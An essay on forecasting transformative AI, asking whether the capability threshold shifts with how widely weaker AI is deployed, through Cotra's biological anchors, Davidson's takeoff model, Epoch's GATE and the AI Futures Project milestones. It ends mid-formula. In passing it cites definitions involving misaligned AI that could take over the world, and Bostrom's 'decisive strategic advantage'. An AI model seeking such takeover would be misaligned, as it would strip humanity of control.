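# Does the Capability Needed for Transformative AI Depend on the Path Taken?

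## What transformative AI means and how its threshold could move

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Funders, forecasters and policy researchers use the term to discuss the consequences of advanced AI without first settling how closely a machine must resemble a human mind. It overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do almost every cognitive task people can do.

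People put weaker AI to work long before transformative AI (TAI) exists, and in doing so they change companies, laws, jobs and their own skills. These changes may raise or lower the capability that a later system needs to transform the world. Forecasts of TAI usually try to name the year when steadily improving AI systems will become capable enough, which assumes that the required capability stays the same in the meantime.

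### From Karnofsky's definition to Cotra's

The term "transformative AI" got its current meaning at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization (now Coefficient Giving) that in 2016 was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave two definitions. The short one covers any AI that "precipitates a transition" comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because this left much to judgment, he added a longer one that a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that "currently (in 2016)" made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or it could be a technology centered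 on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition. Neither definition implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect because he needed the term to help a foundation compare causes. Such a foundation wants to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply, so he started from the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them. This comparison doesn't require AI to be conscious, have emotions or have broad abilities. AGI and "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person) both require broad ability, but Karnofsky wanted to include systems that transform the world through a few domains, for instance by reading the scientific literature and designing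 experiments.

He left open how large the change must be and when to date it. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers kept imagining something too small, partly because business writers were announcing a much more modest "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. In a footnote he added that AI's impact might be "locked in" well before most of it arrives, as the industrial revolution's may have been by 1810. A forecast of TAI could therefore refer to the lock-in or to the upheaval itself, which might be decades apart. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019)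 compared four definitions then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They pointed out that writers used "transformative" for an irreversible effect on one domain (nuclear weapons and war), a technology with uses across the whole economy (electricity) and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which are very different things to predict.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. She conceded the "lack of concreteness" in any definition that doesn't describe the software itself. For forecasting, she pictures a single trained model, copied and used everywhere, that would double the economy within a couple of years "if you dropped it into the world today". Her forecast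 then depends on when someone could afford the computation to train it. Karnofsky's 2021 *Forecasting transformative AI* also keeps an effect in the definition, a "qualitatively different future", but he forecasts when AI will be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

TAI is defined by its effect, but forecasters use a capability as a proxy when they need a date. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's model, includes the suspicion that she would have used the same estimates under a somewhat different definition of TAI. The proxy is only as good as the link between capability and effect, and the word "today" in Cotra's phrase ties that link to the world as it was when she wrote.

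### Capability, effect and relative strength

People who talk about "the" threshold for advanced AI may mean any of three things.

A capability threshold is a set of tasks that a system must be able to do. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), an Open Philanthropy study of how fast AI might go from significant to overwhelming, defines AGI as any system or collection of systems that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure partial progress, Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Once the tasks and weights are set, later events can't change them. But later events can change how much AI it takes to replace everyone who does a task. In Davidson's example, if AI takes over email and the people who wrote it move into coding, replacing every human coder will take more AI than before. More copies would have to run, but each copy would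 not have to be more capable.

An effect threshold is the capability at which AI produces a given outcome in the world, such as tenfold growth, mass unemployment or a doubling of scientific progress, so it depends on everything that stands between the system and that outcome. In Davidson's growth model, if physical capital and technology stay as they are while the supply of cognitive labor goes to infinity, output rises only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace materials and machines. The same AI would have a larger effect in a world with more robots. Effects also take time to appear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when society starts to transform. When American factories electrified,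 productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. The researchers doubt that AI will be as slow, since software spreads through the cloud and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

A relative threshold compares the AI with whoever might resist it or compete with it. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. How capable a system must be to gain such a lead depends on how capable everyone else is, and they may by then have AI of their own.

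Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals were not the ones its makers intended. The first condition is an effect, while the second depends on how well the world can resist. Years of deployment could easily lower the capability needed to meet the first, by preparing laboratories to use strong AI well, while raising the capability needed to meet the second, by preparing governments to contain it.

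### The threshold as a function of the world

A little notation keeps this straight. Fix an effect E, such as an economy that doubles every 2.5 years. Let w stand for the state of the world: its machinery, laws, firms, skills, defenses and the AI already in use. Then

T(w) = the lowest capability c such that AI of capability c, deployed in world w, produces E.

The notation makes the questionable assumption that capability runs along a single scale. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky doubted that anyone could label the vertical axis of such a chart without a fierce dispute among experts. He also offered an analogy that fits a constant T well. Water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone watching the temperature climb can predict that it will boil at 212°F.

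The analogy can be taken further than he took it. Water boils at 212°F at sea level but at about 203°F in Denver, where the air pressure is lower. In the same way, the threshold T(w) varies with w. In a sealed pot, heating the water raises the pressure, which raises the boiling point. Path dependence is similar, because progress toward the threshold can move the threshold itself.

Consider two worlds at the same date with equally capable AI in their laboratories. In w₁, people have deployed each generation of AI widely, and in w₂ they have not. The threshold is path-dependent if T(w₁) and T(w₂) differ. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes worlds that would fit this comparison. On a "silent" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough, and AGI arrives in a world much like the present one. On a "turbocharged economy" path, AGI arrives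 after people have learned by trial and error to handle autonomous systems, large numbers of workers have lost their jobs, and perhaps different groups have come to power. Forethought uses these paths to decide what to work on now and does not estimate T for any of them, but it seems very unlikely that T would be the same on all of them.

Economists have an older and broader use of the phrase. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, following Brian Arthur's work on technological "lock-in", apply it to a technology so widely used that changing course becomes extremely difficult, whether or not that course was a good one. One of their examples, the QWERTY keyboard, dates from an 1878 patent and also shows how a threshold can depend on history. A rival layout needed to be only a little better in 1878, but today it would have to be better by enough to justify retraining everyone who types, even though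 the merits of the layouts haven't changed.

### What path dependence is not

Forecasters revise their views of what TAI requires for several reasons, and most of them are not path dependence.

The world changes over time on every path. Ord observes that if TAI arrives in 2035 instead of 2028, it will probably meet a different American president, different leading AI companies and quite possibly a different geopolitical order. T may well have shifted by then. But much of this change would have happened whether or not anyone deployed weak AI, and that part moves the threshold equally in w₁ and w₂. Isolating the effect of deployment therefore requires comparing the two worlds at the same date, because comparing one world at two dates would also include the effects of everything else that changed.

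A forecaster's estimate of the threshold can also change while the threshold stays the same. Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude. New evidence could halve that range or shift its middle without changing how much computation is needed.

The meanings of terms also shift. Ord mentions an article in *Nature* arguing that present systems already deserve the name AGI, while he would set the bar somewhat higher. Settling that disagreement would not make any system more or less transformative, but wording can make a large difference to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

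### Ten times faster than when?

Cotra's definition is the most precise of the effect-based ones, but it depends on an unstated choice of baseline. An economy that doubles every D years has an annual growth rate of 2^(1/D) − 1, so doubling every 25 years means growth of about 2.8% a year, and doubling every 2.5 years means about 32%. If weaker AI has already cut the doubling time to 12.5 years, "ten times faster" measured from there means doubling every 1.25 years, or about 74% a year.

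| Base for the comparison | Growth at the base | Ten times faster | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 25 years (Cotra) | 2.8% | 2.5 years | 32% |
| Doubling in 19 years (world output to 2019, in Davidson's table) | 3.7% | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Doubling in 12.5 years (weaker AI already at work) | 5.7% | 1.25 years | 74% |

Two forecasters watching the same economy could thus disagree about whether TAI had arrived. If growth reached 32%, one would say yes, while the other, whose base was the economy that doubled every 12.5 years, would say growth was only five times faster. Because they disagree about E, they also disagree about T(w) in the same world, so a dispute over base dates can be mistaken for a finding about path dependence. Moving the base forward over time also makes the threshold depend on the path by construction, since every gain in growth from weak AI raises the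 target for strong AI.

A forecaster who always compares growth with the recent past might never identify a transformation. Davidson reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed in 2017 that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 24 years, the next four would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years. Growth would end up sixteen times faster than it began, but no doubling would be ten times faster than the one before it, so a tenfold threshold would never be met.

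Part of the problem is the use of ratios. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of an earlier report by Davidson, the economist Benjamin Jones objected that "ratios of growth rates seem misleading". Historically, growth accelerated tenfold if it started at 0.3% a year and a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%, but the gain is about three percentage points either way. Measuring the gain in percentage points also makes the choice of base date matter less. Cotra's target of 32% adds about 29 points to a 2.8% growth rate, and adding 29 points to a 5.7% rate gives a similar target of 35%. Davidson agreed with the direction of the criticism but would keep ratios, so long as the base is a rate that societies sustained for several consecutive doublings. By that rule, 5.7% growth, which doubles the economy every 12.5 years, would have to last 25 years or more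 before it could serve as the base. That is a decent reason to measure from before AI.

Not everyone requires a tenfold increase. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario for 2030 in which AI has "transformative effects" and output grows 15% a year, doubling about every five years. That is half the growth rate Cotra requires.

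### Four positions, one history

Once E and its base date are fixed, there are four views about T. Some hold that it stays fixed. In Davidson's framework, as Open Philanthropy summarizes it, some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms reduce that amount. Others think that gradual deployment lowers the threshold, because firms, institutions and workers adapt to AI in advance and leave less for a later system to do. Others think that gradual deployment raises it, because people use early AI to strengthen themselves and their defenses before a stronger system arrives. Still others, including Ord, deny that there is a single threshold to move. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, where hikers are clearly inside the cloud at some height but can't name the step at which they entered it.

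There is little evidence on whether T depends on the path, because we can observe only one path. Until a transformation happens, we can learn at most that T exceeds the capability deployed so far. Once it happens, we will have an upper limit on T for that world alone, whereas path dependence concerns the gap between T(w₁) and T(w₂) in two different worlds. Karnofsky said his forecasts relied on judgment because he had no series of similar past forecasts to check them against, and a forecaster who also wants to know what would have happened on another path has even less evidence. Comparing countries and industries that adopt AI at different speeds helps a little. But a country that adopts slowly still trades with faster adopters and can use the same models, so it is a poor proxy for a world in which nobody deployed them.

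## Forecasts built on a fixed computing requirement

The best-known forecasts of TAI measure the threshold by the computation needed to train a capable enough system. In these forecasts, using weaker AI along the way can help people reach that threshold sooner but doesn't change it.

### How the biological anchors work

The approach took its modern form in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when that much would become affordable. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a computer.

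Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra started from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, since it has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten operations. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. Human designs tend to be roughly 100 times less efficient than evolution's, but the model could have somewhat less than the full range of human abilities, which reduces the requirement by a factor of ten.

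Training such a model costs far more than running it for a second. Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does in each second of its experience, about 10^16 FLOP. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, which she put at about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs, and she estimated K and α from existing research on neural networks. H is the "effective horizon", or how long the model acts before it learns whether it did well. A language model predicting the next word finds out in about a second, while a model learning to manage long projects might wait years. H was her largest source of uncertainty. Training computation is proportional to H, so a horizon of one year requires about 30 million times as much as a horizon of one second. Her median estimates therefore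 run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

Three of Ajeya Cotra's six anchors use short, medium and long horizons. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 30, about 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that researchers could write down an infant's learning algorithm. The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, in case researchers have to repeat evolution's search. The genome anchor falls between these two and assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

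Deciding how much weight to give each anchor took the most judgment. Cotra told Filan that she marked down the lifetime and genome anchors because they seemed unlike anything that had worked in machine learning. She also marked down any estimate so low that a transformative model would already be cheap to build, since somebody would probably have built one. Giving all six anchors equal weight produced a similar median date.

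In Cotra's forecast, three trends eventually make the required computation affordable. Better algorithms halve the computation needed about every two and a half years, and better chips double the computation that a dollar buys at about the same pace. At 2020 prices, about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a training run requiring 10^35 FLOP would have cost 10^18 dollars, ten thousand times the world's annual output. By 2050, after twelve of these periods, algorithms would cut the computation about 4,000-fold and chips would cut its price about 4,000-fold, reducing the cost to about $60 billion. The third trend is spending. Cotra expected the largest training runs to reach about $200 billion and to grow slowly after that, so a developer in 2050 could pay. Over her whole range of requirements, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog essay on the report, she found a 10% chance of TAI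 by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What stays in 2020

Cotra's estimate starts from the algorithms and economy of 2020. She then allows the algorithms to improve but doesn't change the economy that the finished model would enter. She is estimating T(w) for the world of 2020 and comparing it with AI that may not arrive until the 2050s.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to produce a given capability, but this doesn't count as a falling threshold. The requirement stays constant when measured in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

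Cotra described that capability to Filan as roughly a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy, though perhaps a little more than necessary, and that a system far below it in many respects would not be transformative "if trained today". Her judgment assumes that the model is dropped into the present world, where no weaker model has already changed the economy.

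Cotra thought that weaker models, trained on short horizons, could take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of the labor people do, and she described how developers might build one to answer customer service calls. In a footnote she added that automation creates new work. Technology has already taken over most of the labor people did in 1500, mainly farming, with little long-term effect on the share of people who can find jobs. But neither the early automation nor the new work affects her computing requirement.

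### Davidson's model: faster progress toward the same target

Unlike Cotra's forecast, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the summary of his Open Philanthropy report, accounts for AI helping to build better AI. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

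Davidson's choice to weight tasks by their 2020 value matters because a task tends to lose its share of spending once machines do it cheaply. Suppose AI takes over tasks that made up 20% of the value in 2020, and their price falls until they make up only 5%. Measured by current spending, AI would seem to have automated only 5% of the economy. The 2020 weights prevent this, but they leave out tasks invented later. Davidson concedes in a footnote that the economy's set of tasks isn't literally fixed and that AI will help create new ones.

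His best guess is that AI needs 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, measured by what 2020 algorithms would need, to do 20% of these tasks and 10^36 to do them all. The evidence for this gap of four orders of magnitude is thin, and he allows anything from one to eight. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brain size with IQ suggest only about two.

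Inside the gap, automation speeds up further automation. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. If AI workers are unlimited, Davidson guesses that output could rise as much as eightfold before the remaining human tasks limit it. The same applies to research on chips and algorithms, and faster research leads to larger effective training runs, which automate more tasks.

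Davidson comes close to comparing a world that deploys its AI with one that doesn't. He begins with a simple calculation that leaves out automation, which he likens to a world where developers use their AI only for demonstrations. His full model takes about 12 years to cross the gap with automation switched off and about five with it on. When he also varied the other inputs, the median fell to three years. Deployment makes the crossing much faster, but the requirement is 10^36 FLOP in both worlds.

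| Requirement for full automation (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap from 20% to 100% of tasks (orders of magnitude) | TAI by Cotra's method | Nearly all cognitive work automatable, Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson's dates are earlier even though his milestone is more demanding than TAI. Across the full range of requirements he took from Cotra, his median year for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 by her method. He also found that, for a given requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner because AI starts to help earlier.

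One part of the model lets the state of the world change how capable a system must be. Davidson calculates that by the time developers train the first AGI, they will have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of it. They could use those chips to give a weaker model more time to think, and a hundred times the thinking might make up for a training run ten times too small. He believes this could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, which brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. The stock of chips depends partly on the money that earlier AI has earned, so this is a narrow kind of path dependence. Davidson leaves out the broader kinds. He assumes no delay between developing AI and deploying it, so slow firms and cautious regulators have no effect in the model, although he expects them to matter in reality.

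### GATE: a requirement the user types in

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines the same idea with a standard economic growth model. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. Automation raises output, and the planner can invest the extra output in more automation.

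A short formula links computing to automation. With the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. From there the share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at 10^36.5:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀C − 30.5) / 6

Each tenfold increase in C, the effective compute, adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. At 10^33.5, halfway along the line, that share is 55%. Epoch AI also uses T for the point of full automation, but its T doesn't vary with the state of the world. The user sets it between 10^33 and 10^41, and it stays fixed for the whole simulation.

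The list of tasks doesn't change either. Epoch AI calls its task space "static and exogenous", meaning that nothing in the simulation can add a task or make one easier. It acknowledges that some commentators expect new kinds of work to prevent full automation. Users can choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. This choice changes how fast the economy grows but doesn't directly affect the computation needed to replace everyone.

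An optional setting in *GATE* makes the planner unsure how much computing power automation requires. The planner starts with several possible curves for this requirement, observes which tasks AI takes over, and revises its beliefs and investments accordingly. One of the curves is true from the start, so the requirement stays fixed while the planner's estimate of it changes.

The default of 10^36.5 and Davidson's range of requirements both come from Cotra, so the three models' estimates of the threshold aren't independent. Their agreement is no evidence that the threshold is correct or that it stays fixed.

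### Did the threshold move in 2022?

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for TAI about ten years earlier, to around 2040, and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The first reason she listed was that she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would let them do it in one, and the AI scientist would then speed up everything else. A model that automates AI research would also need less training, because programming gives quick feedback and the model wouldn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do.

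This was a change in her estimate. She gave no sign that companies, laws or workers had changed between 2020 and 2022 in a way that let a weaker system do the job. Anyone could have made the same argument in July 2020, and if it is right, the bar was already lower than she had thought. Another of her corrections was plainly a change in estimate too, because she had underestimated nearly tenfold how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

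Changes in the world may still have lowered T a little between 2020 and 2022, though Cotra's case for the lower bar didn't depend on them. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if that is the main bottleneck, replacing them with AI will speed up research much less than tenfold. An automated researcher would therefore achieve more in a world with more chips, and AI companies were buying more each year.

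### The dates against the record

All these median dates now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on John Crox's comparison of the two older models with data that Epoch AI gathered later. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which was threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

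Cotra said she spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't aim at it directly. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system.

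The error in the growth rate shifts the forecast by about a decade. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Going from there to a fixed requirement of 10^36 FLOP takes about 23 years if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than 13 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, in which AI also helps with the research, the forecast date for AGI was 2030.

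This record tests the speed but gives little evidence about the computing requirement. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the computation in the lifetime anchor, and did not transform the economy, which counts against the lowest estimates. Nobody can check the 10^36 figure this way until a transformation happens. Astral Codex Ten finds that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is an impression. Later forecasts, including the AI Futures Model, aim for a more measurable target.

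### The case for holding the requirement fixed

Cotra's main defense is that a fixed requirement makes the question answerable. She shared Karnofsky's doubt that people could agree on a scale for how impressive AI is. She told Filan that some people had said to her that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years from automating the rest, while others thought it had solved vision, hearing and language and was a couple of years away. Computation gives everyone a common scale, and using it narrowed her range from between one and a thousand years to roughly 10 to 80. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, granted that the method had little track record but still thought it the best available way to estimate when TAI will arrive.

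A fixed requirement also lets a forecaster trace mistakes. Crox could replace a few growth rates, leave everything else alone and see how far the forecast date moved. If the requirement had also been changing by an unknown amount each year, he couldn't have told whether an error came from his assumptions about algorithms or from the change in the requirement. These are good reasons to assume a fixed requirement, but they don't show that the requirement is fixed.

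A better argument for a fixed requirement is that the virtual human is a demanding standard. Suppose that by 2040 people have moved into jobs that don't exist today. If they can do those jobs remotely, an AI that matches a remote worker's abilities, including the ability to learn, can do them too. As in Davidson's email example, the new work may then require more copies of the AI but not a more capable model. If so, Davidson's fixed list of tasks is a harmless simplification, at least for full automation. The AI's effect could still depend on what the law allows, and Epoch AI notes that *GATE* leaves out rules that might keep AI from working as lawyers or judges.

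The argument is weaker when the required capability is lower. A virtual human is so capable that the details of the world it enters matter less. An AI that can only do AI research transforms the world only if companies hand their research over to it, have enough chips to test its ideas, and go on to build systems that can do everything else. Cotra's 2022 threshold is probably closer to the real minimum than her 2020 threshold, but it also depends more on the state of the world.

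## Milestones measured against today's world

Cotra reasoned from the human brain in 2020 because AI systems were then too weak to be much of a guide. By 2025 forecasters could look at how well AI systems wrote software and extend the trend. The most detailed forecast of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario *AI 2027* that spring. Like Cotra and Davidson, the group expresses the capability required as an amount of effective compute, but it infers that amount from the performance of existing systems and specifies more carefully the world in which a system has to succeed.

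Their model follows a leading AI company through three stages. First AI takes over the company's coding. Then it takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the last stage AI improves itself without human help. Depending on the assumptions, this stage either reaches superintelligence within months or fizzles out until more computing power arrives. Three milestones matter most:

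| Milestone | What the AI must match | Computing power it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The output of the company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The research taste of the company's researchers, if each were as good as the best of them | 1% of the company's supply, besides the 5% for coding |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The people doing 95% of remote jobs in the US | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of those jobs |

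All three definitions require the AI to be able to do the work "if dropped into present day", whatever the world looks like when someone builds it.

### What the condition holds still

Suppose that by 2030 AI has taken over half of the remote jobs that Americans held in 2025, and the people who held them have moved into work that AI does badly. AI could then do few of the remote jobs that exist in 2030. The same thing could happen again in 2035, so AI might keep improving for decades without ever being able to do 95% of the remote jobs that exist at the time. Conversely, if many of the new jobs consisted of approving what an AI had drafted, a fairly modest system might do 95% of them. The AI Futures Project avoids both problems by measuring AI against the jobs that existed when the project set its milestone.

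It also gives the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. An AI that could do an accountant's job therefore qualifies even if accounting firms would take ten years to adopt it.

The forecasters went further for artificial superintelligence (ASI), their highest milestone. An ASI must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. That gap depends on who is in the profession. If AI did most legal work and only the best lawyers stayed on, the median lawyer would be closer to the best one, and the bar for ASI would fall. Because professions differ in size and competence, the forecasters define the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, if they had all trained for the job. This definition also keeps the bar from moving when AI changes who works in a profession.

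### The case for a frozen baseline

A frozen baseline lets people who disagree about deployment forecast the same event. If one forecaster expects AI to eliminate much of the software profession by 2030 and another expects it to create millions of programming jobs, they can still compare their dates for AC.

Measuring AI against today's world also makes the available evidence relevant. Researchers can time today's programmers and see how much faster they work with AI. Nobody has data on the programmers of 2030, so a forecaster measuring AI against them would first have to forecast AI progress through 2029 and its effect on their skills and number.

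The easiest weakness to fix is that "present day" has no date, which naming a month in the definitions would solve. Karnofsky wrote "currently (in 2016)" and Davidson used 2020 wages, but the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. If each revision starts from its own present, the baseline will keep moving forward as AI advances. Software companies changed quickly even during the model's first months. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

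A more serious limit, which Cotra's forecast shares, is the choice to measure against a fixed baseline, today's world. An AI that reaches the required level in 2030 will enter the world of 2030, where its effect may be larger or smaller than it would be today. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the time until a system has particular capabilities separately from the time until it has some impact on the physical world. Someone who believes in path dependence could accept every date the AI Futures Project gives for capabilities and still doubt that those dates help much in predicting when the impact will come.

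### Two tests for an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project describes AC in two ways. The formal definition, shown in the table and taken from a footnote to the original model, is that the AI alone could keep the project going as fast as the company's human coders could without AI. In the April update, AC arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave almost the same description in August.

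The forecasters treat these as one milestone, but they can come apart. Let A(c, w) be what an AI of capability c gets done by itself in world w, and let H(w) be what the company's engineers would get done without AI. Write w₀ for the present day and w for the world in which the company makes its choice. Then

formal definition: A(c, w₀) ≥ H(w₀)

firing test: A(c, w) ≥ H(w)

Suppose the engineers of 2025 could produce 100 units of software a month without AI. They then spend their time directing AI agents and lose the habit of writing code, so that by 2029 they could produce only 70 without AI. An AI that produces 80 by itself passes the firing test, since the company would lose more by giving up the AI than by giving up the engineers. It fails the formal definition, because the engineers of 2025 could produce 100. If the engineers had stayed in practice, the same AI would fail both, so only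 the firing test depends on the path.

Other changes inside the company have similar effects. If agents have written most of its code, its engineers may need months to understand the code well enough to work on it alone, which makes it harder to give up AI. Salaries also matter because a company choosing between people and machines considers cost as well as output. The supply of chips matters too. If a company's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, 5% of its supply in two years will equal about a third of its supply today, so a less efficient AI could match the engineers by running many more copies. The formal definition excludes this effect of chip supply by limiting the AI to present-day computing power.

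The firing test could also get harder, because H(w) would rise if a company used AI to build better conventional programming tools or hired more and better engineers.

In 2025 the difference hardly mattered, because most professional programmers had learned to work without AI. It matters more for a milestone that may be years away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) describes SAR in a way that falls between the two tests. A company has SAR once it would rather hand all its research to AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This is less sensitive to lost skills than a test against the company's own staff, since the best researchers may stay in practice when most people don't. But it still doesn't specify which year's researchers to compare against.

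### Three ways to set the requirement

The forecasters next estimate how much effective compute AC requires. Their first method uses time horizons, a measure from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. The forecasters extend the trend in coding time horizons until it reaches a length they think corresponds to AC.

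Nobody knows what that length is. In December 2025 Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. He chose three years, then cut this to one year in April because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Like Cotra in 2022, he revised his estimate, while the definition of AC stayed the same.

Perhaps no finite time horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo argues that, on the most natural reading, an AI with a one-month horizon is a better choice than a person for coding tasks that take people much less than a month, but a worse one for tasks that take much longer. Since people would still do better at some longer tasks whatever the AI's finite horizon, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would need an infinite one, and a horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite. A company might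 not need an infinite horizon if it could break its largest projects into pieces that take a year or less, but it is hard to know in advance whether it could.

The forecasters answer that each doubling may come faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. At 95%, this takes 80 months, and if every doubling takes equally long, the horizon never becomes infinite. The date therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of data. Switching to a steady exponential, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

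In August the forecasters therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. They now give it the most weight. In its simplest form it has three parameters, for which Kokotajlo's median values are:

- an uplift of 2x for programmers at leading AI companies today
- five months for (uplift − 1) to double
- an uplift of 20x at AC

They subtract 1 because a programmer with no help from AI has an uplift of 1, so (uplift − 1) measures the gain. After t months,

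uplift = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5)

If the speedup is 2x in August 2026 and the amount above 1x doubles every five months, it reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. It reaches 20x after 5 × log₂19 ≈ 21 months, in May 2028. The starting value of 2x is a compromise between a METR trial that found barely any speedup and a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported about 4x.

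A reader of the August update objected that uplift measures the wrong thing. However much AI speeds up a programmer, the company may still get nothing done with no programmers at all. The objection is a good one, and a standard formula known as Amdahl's law shows why. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the speedup is

1 / (1 − f)

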